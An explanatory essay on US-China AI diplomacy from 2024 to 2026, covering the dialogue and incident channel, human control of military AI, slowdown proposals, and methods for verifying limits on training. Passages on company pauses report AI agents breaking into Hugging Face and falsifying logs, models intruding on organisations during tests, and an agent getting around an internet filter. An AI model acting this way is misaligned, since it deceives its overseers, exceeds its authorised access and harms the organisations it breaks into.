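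Warning a rival about an AI accident reveals information. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake. If Washington quickly admits it, Beijing is less likely to retaliate, but it also learns what the agent can do and how its developer lost control of it. Beijing must still decide whether to believe Washington, since a government that had attacked on purpose could use the same channel to claim it was an accident.

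Restricting how a military uses AI often slows its response. A government gives up almost nothing by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, because no head of government wants a machine to make that decision. But a ship under attack from a hundred drones would be much harder to defend if a person had to approve every shot.

Slowing AI development means giving up some capability, and one side may lose more than the other. So far, the two governments have discussed only limits that would require them to give up less.

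### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called the talks constructive, but objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology.

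The first shared commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government published a matching line. The United States had already made this commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Biden gave up nothing new. The commitment covers only the decision itself, so a president could still have to judge, perhaps within ten minutes, whether to believe a model's warning that enemy missiles were on their way.

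Little further cooperation followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report carried by TAG24. Neither government mentioned AI in its main written summary of the visit. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers trade, Taiwan and Ukraine, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives details on aircraft, beef and poultry.

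The news about AI came from officials' remarks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Five days after the summit talks, a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo talked about developing AI and governing it better but did not mention non-state actors.

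Keeping powerful models away from criminals takes power from neither the United States nor China, which should make it easier to agree on. But a strict rule would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open.

China had its own reason to talk. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials there first dismissed Claude Mythos as American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The same worry also gives Beijing a reason to keep speeding up its own work on AI agents, which Lee expected it to do.

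### The dialogue and the incident channel

Officials met again just before Xi's visit to Washington in September and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

This time the two governments' written accounts nearly match. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced both as well, but wrote "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and said that the two countries had agreed to use that name, though the Chinese ministry kept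 writing "AI".

The two countries disagree more seriously about the purpose of the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). China's position had hardly changed since Geneva.

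Neither government has defined an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggested triggers for notification. Paul Triolo proposed that a government should give notice when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought that both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons.

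Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. That would meet Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's, since nobody lost electricity or medical care. A low threshold would produce many warnings and reveal more secrets, but with a high one the two countries might not use the channel until a crisis had begun.

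Triolo also pointed out that a government cannot pass on what it doesn't know. Both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the messages. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so a hotline would not have helped during that time.

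Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to settle for its present position. This argument seems right about limits on capability but is less convincing about accidents, because a false alarm can hurt the country that is ahead as much as the one behind.

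In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Such exchanges could be riskier than they seem. A test of whether a model can build a cyberweapon also measures progress towards one, so each side will probably share its general procedures and keep the hardest tests to itself.

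### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

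The first promise covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only major actions and would let a drone choose its own target. Later in the interview Bessent repeated the narrower promise, saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That promise is easier to believe, since neither country's armed forces are likely to give up automatic missile defences, which have to react faster than a person can.

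The Chinese account is vaguer. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, runaway agents or AI in general, and Xi was saying what the two countries should do rather than describing what they had agreed.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work. The Reuters and VOA reports on Shenzhen also do not mention a session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had promised one for November. The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in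 Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. For now, the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons remains clearer because both governments published it.

"Involved" could also mean very little. An officer with ten minutes to approve a software-generated list of 100 targets has six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that unless the two governments specify which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Outsiders also could not easily check compliance, because an army could require a human signature in peacetime and remove that step with a software update on the first day of a war.

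On the day of the meeting, Trump also told Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* includes more of the speech. His position is compatible with what Bessent described, because a rule about who gives the order to attack does not stop an American company from training a stronger model. The United States could obey the rule and keep its whole lead in AI.

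### The calls to slow down

A slowdown would directly affect that lead. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

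Amodei's first step is easy for companies to accept, because they can keep working at full speed with an evaluator in the building. The second is harder, because competing companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Chinese developers could gain on them while they wait. So the second step depends a good deal on the third.

What a slowdown would do to the balance of power depends on its design. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, both countries normally progress at the same speed, and an agreement lasts at least until the follower has had time to catch up:

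| Agreement | American lead after a year, in months of normal progress | When China reaches today's American level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | After 8 months |
| Both work at half speed | 8 | After 16 months |
| Both stop where they are | 8 | Not while the agreement lasts |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | 0 | After 8 months |

The second and third designs suit the United States and the last suits China. A government concerned with its position relative to its rival could therefore favour a slowdown in principle and reject every version the rival would accept. A mixed design might work, such as one that slows the leader to half speed and the follower to three-quarters, but the two sides would have to agree on the size of the leader's lead, and analysts' estimates of it differ by months.

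The Trump administration did not discuss how to design such limits. Within two days of Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Shortly before his September meeting with Xi, he said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed restrictions. At the end of that month, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

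Officials have given three main reasons for refusing limits on development. Trump wants to preserve the American lead and fears that rules would stifle a technology he considers "almost completely good". Kratsios objects to what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Bessent says that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. Preserving the lead is a good reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but it isn't a reason to reject a slowdown by both countries. Kratsios objects to global bodies, but the two governments could make a deal without one. Bessent's argument is the strongest, because defenders would still need good models during a slowdown. The terms could let companies improve their defences with the models they already have.

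Beijing's answer has been less direct. In Washington Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a similar contrast between the two leaders in Shenzhen. But Xi did not offer to slow development, which is a different commitment from keeping AI under human control. He asked the United States to draw on China's strengths in AI instead of guarding against it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. China has long complained that American chip controls hold its companies back. From Beijing's point of view, the United States is already slowing China down without its consent, so a joint slowdown that left the controls in place would add a second restriction.

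China's gentler language is weak evidence that Beijing would accept real limits, because Xi gives up nothing by recommending caution as long as Trump is certain to refuse. Beijing's reply to an American offer of an equal slowdown with inspections would be much stronger evidence.

Pressure for a slowdown has continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay warning that people would struggle to control a vastly more capable superintelligence. Less than two years earlier he had paid for the advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. He asked researchers to leave the "default path" but did not call for a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and went further, asking Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

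### Why company pauses prove little about states

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After an OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access in September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

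These pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work in the middle of a race, though people often say that competition makes this impossible.

But the companies were repairing a fault in their own systems. An airline that grounds its planes to fix a cracked part still intends to fly, and expects to be better off after the repair. OpenAI also faced investigations, angry victims and possible lawsuits, which punish companies much more readily than states. And it could choose which work to stop and when to resume, without proving anything to a competitor.

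A company also risks less by falling behind than a country does. If OpenAI falls three months behind Anthropic, it loses customers, but the United States still has a leading developer. If the United States fell three months behind China, its government would worry about spies and weapons as well as sales. OpenAI announced its September pause in the same week that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The comparable step for a government would be to order all its developers to stop while its rival carried on, which neither government has done.

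### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Two governments that wanted a slowdown would each need to know that the other was keeping to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager, Anka Reuel and colleagues, examines how states could check compliance with several possible agreements. It concludes that many agreements could probably be checked without speculative new technology, although some would first require states to invest heavily in new equipment and install it.

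An example shows what the inspectors would be looking for. Suppose both countries banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, one of the marks of an advanced model in China's draft export rules. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

A cheat with a year to spare would need only about 8,000.

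Few factories can make advanced chips or the fast memory they require, so inspectors could start counting chips there and follow each one to a data centre. Existing chips would be harder to count, especially smuggled ones and Huawei's, whose numbers Beijing would prefer not to disclose. Missing 3 per cent of a million chips as good as H100s would leave enough uncounted for the forbidden run, and even a complete count wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

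Power use is easier to observe from outside, because satellites can see substations and cooling equipment. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 29,000 of them need about 41 megawatts. That is a lot for one building but only about a thousandth of China's data-centre capacity. The operator could also hide the chips beside a steelworks or divide the training run among several sites. Power use also reveals little about whether a site is training models or serving customers, so it is more useful for finding unknown sites than for checking what known ones are doing.

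Inspectors inside the building could learn more by comparing the equipment with the declared list, reading the operating records and interviewing staff. But they might also see model weights, customers' data or military work. Amodei's embedded evaluators could get some practice at this kind of inspection, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an evaluator chosen by an American company. Inspectors also can't visit a site they don't know about, but a large secret run needs many engineers, and one of them might report it. For that reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding checks that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers, to the technical ones.

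The last method is for chips to record their own use. Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out a version in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched a declared and permitted run.

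They would not have to examine many. Suppose the forbidden run used 29,000 of a million declared chips, or 2.9 per cent. If inspectors picked 100 chips at random, their chance of finding at least one from that run would be:

1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that there are no chips beyond the million. An owner with months of private access to a chip might alter it, so Baker and colleagues also consider separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. They note that many of these tools do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker. Chips already in use mostly lack the necessary features. Trust is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer concerns about back doors in the H20, and Beijing would be at least as suspicious of an American chip that openly reported to inspectors. Washington would have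 the same suspicion of Chinese-made chips.

The inspection methods work better together, because anyone who hides chips from the count still has to power them and find people to run them. But inspection gets harder every year. If better training methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, in two years a developer could match today's forbidden model with a ninth of the computing. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors who once looked for 29,000 chips would be looking for about 3,200.
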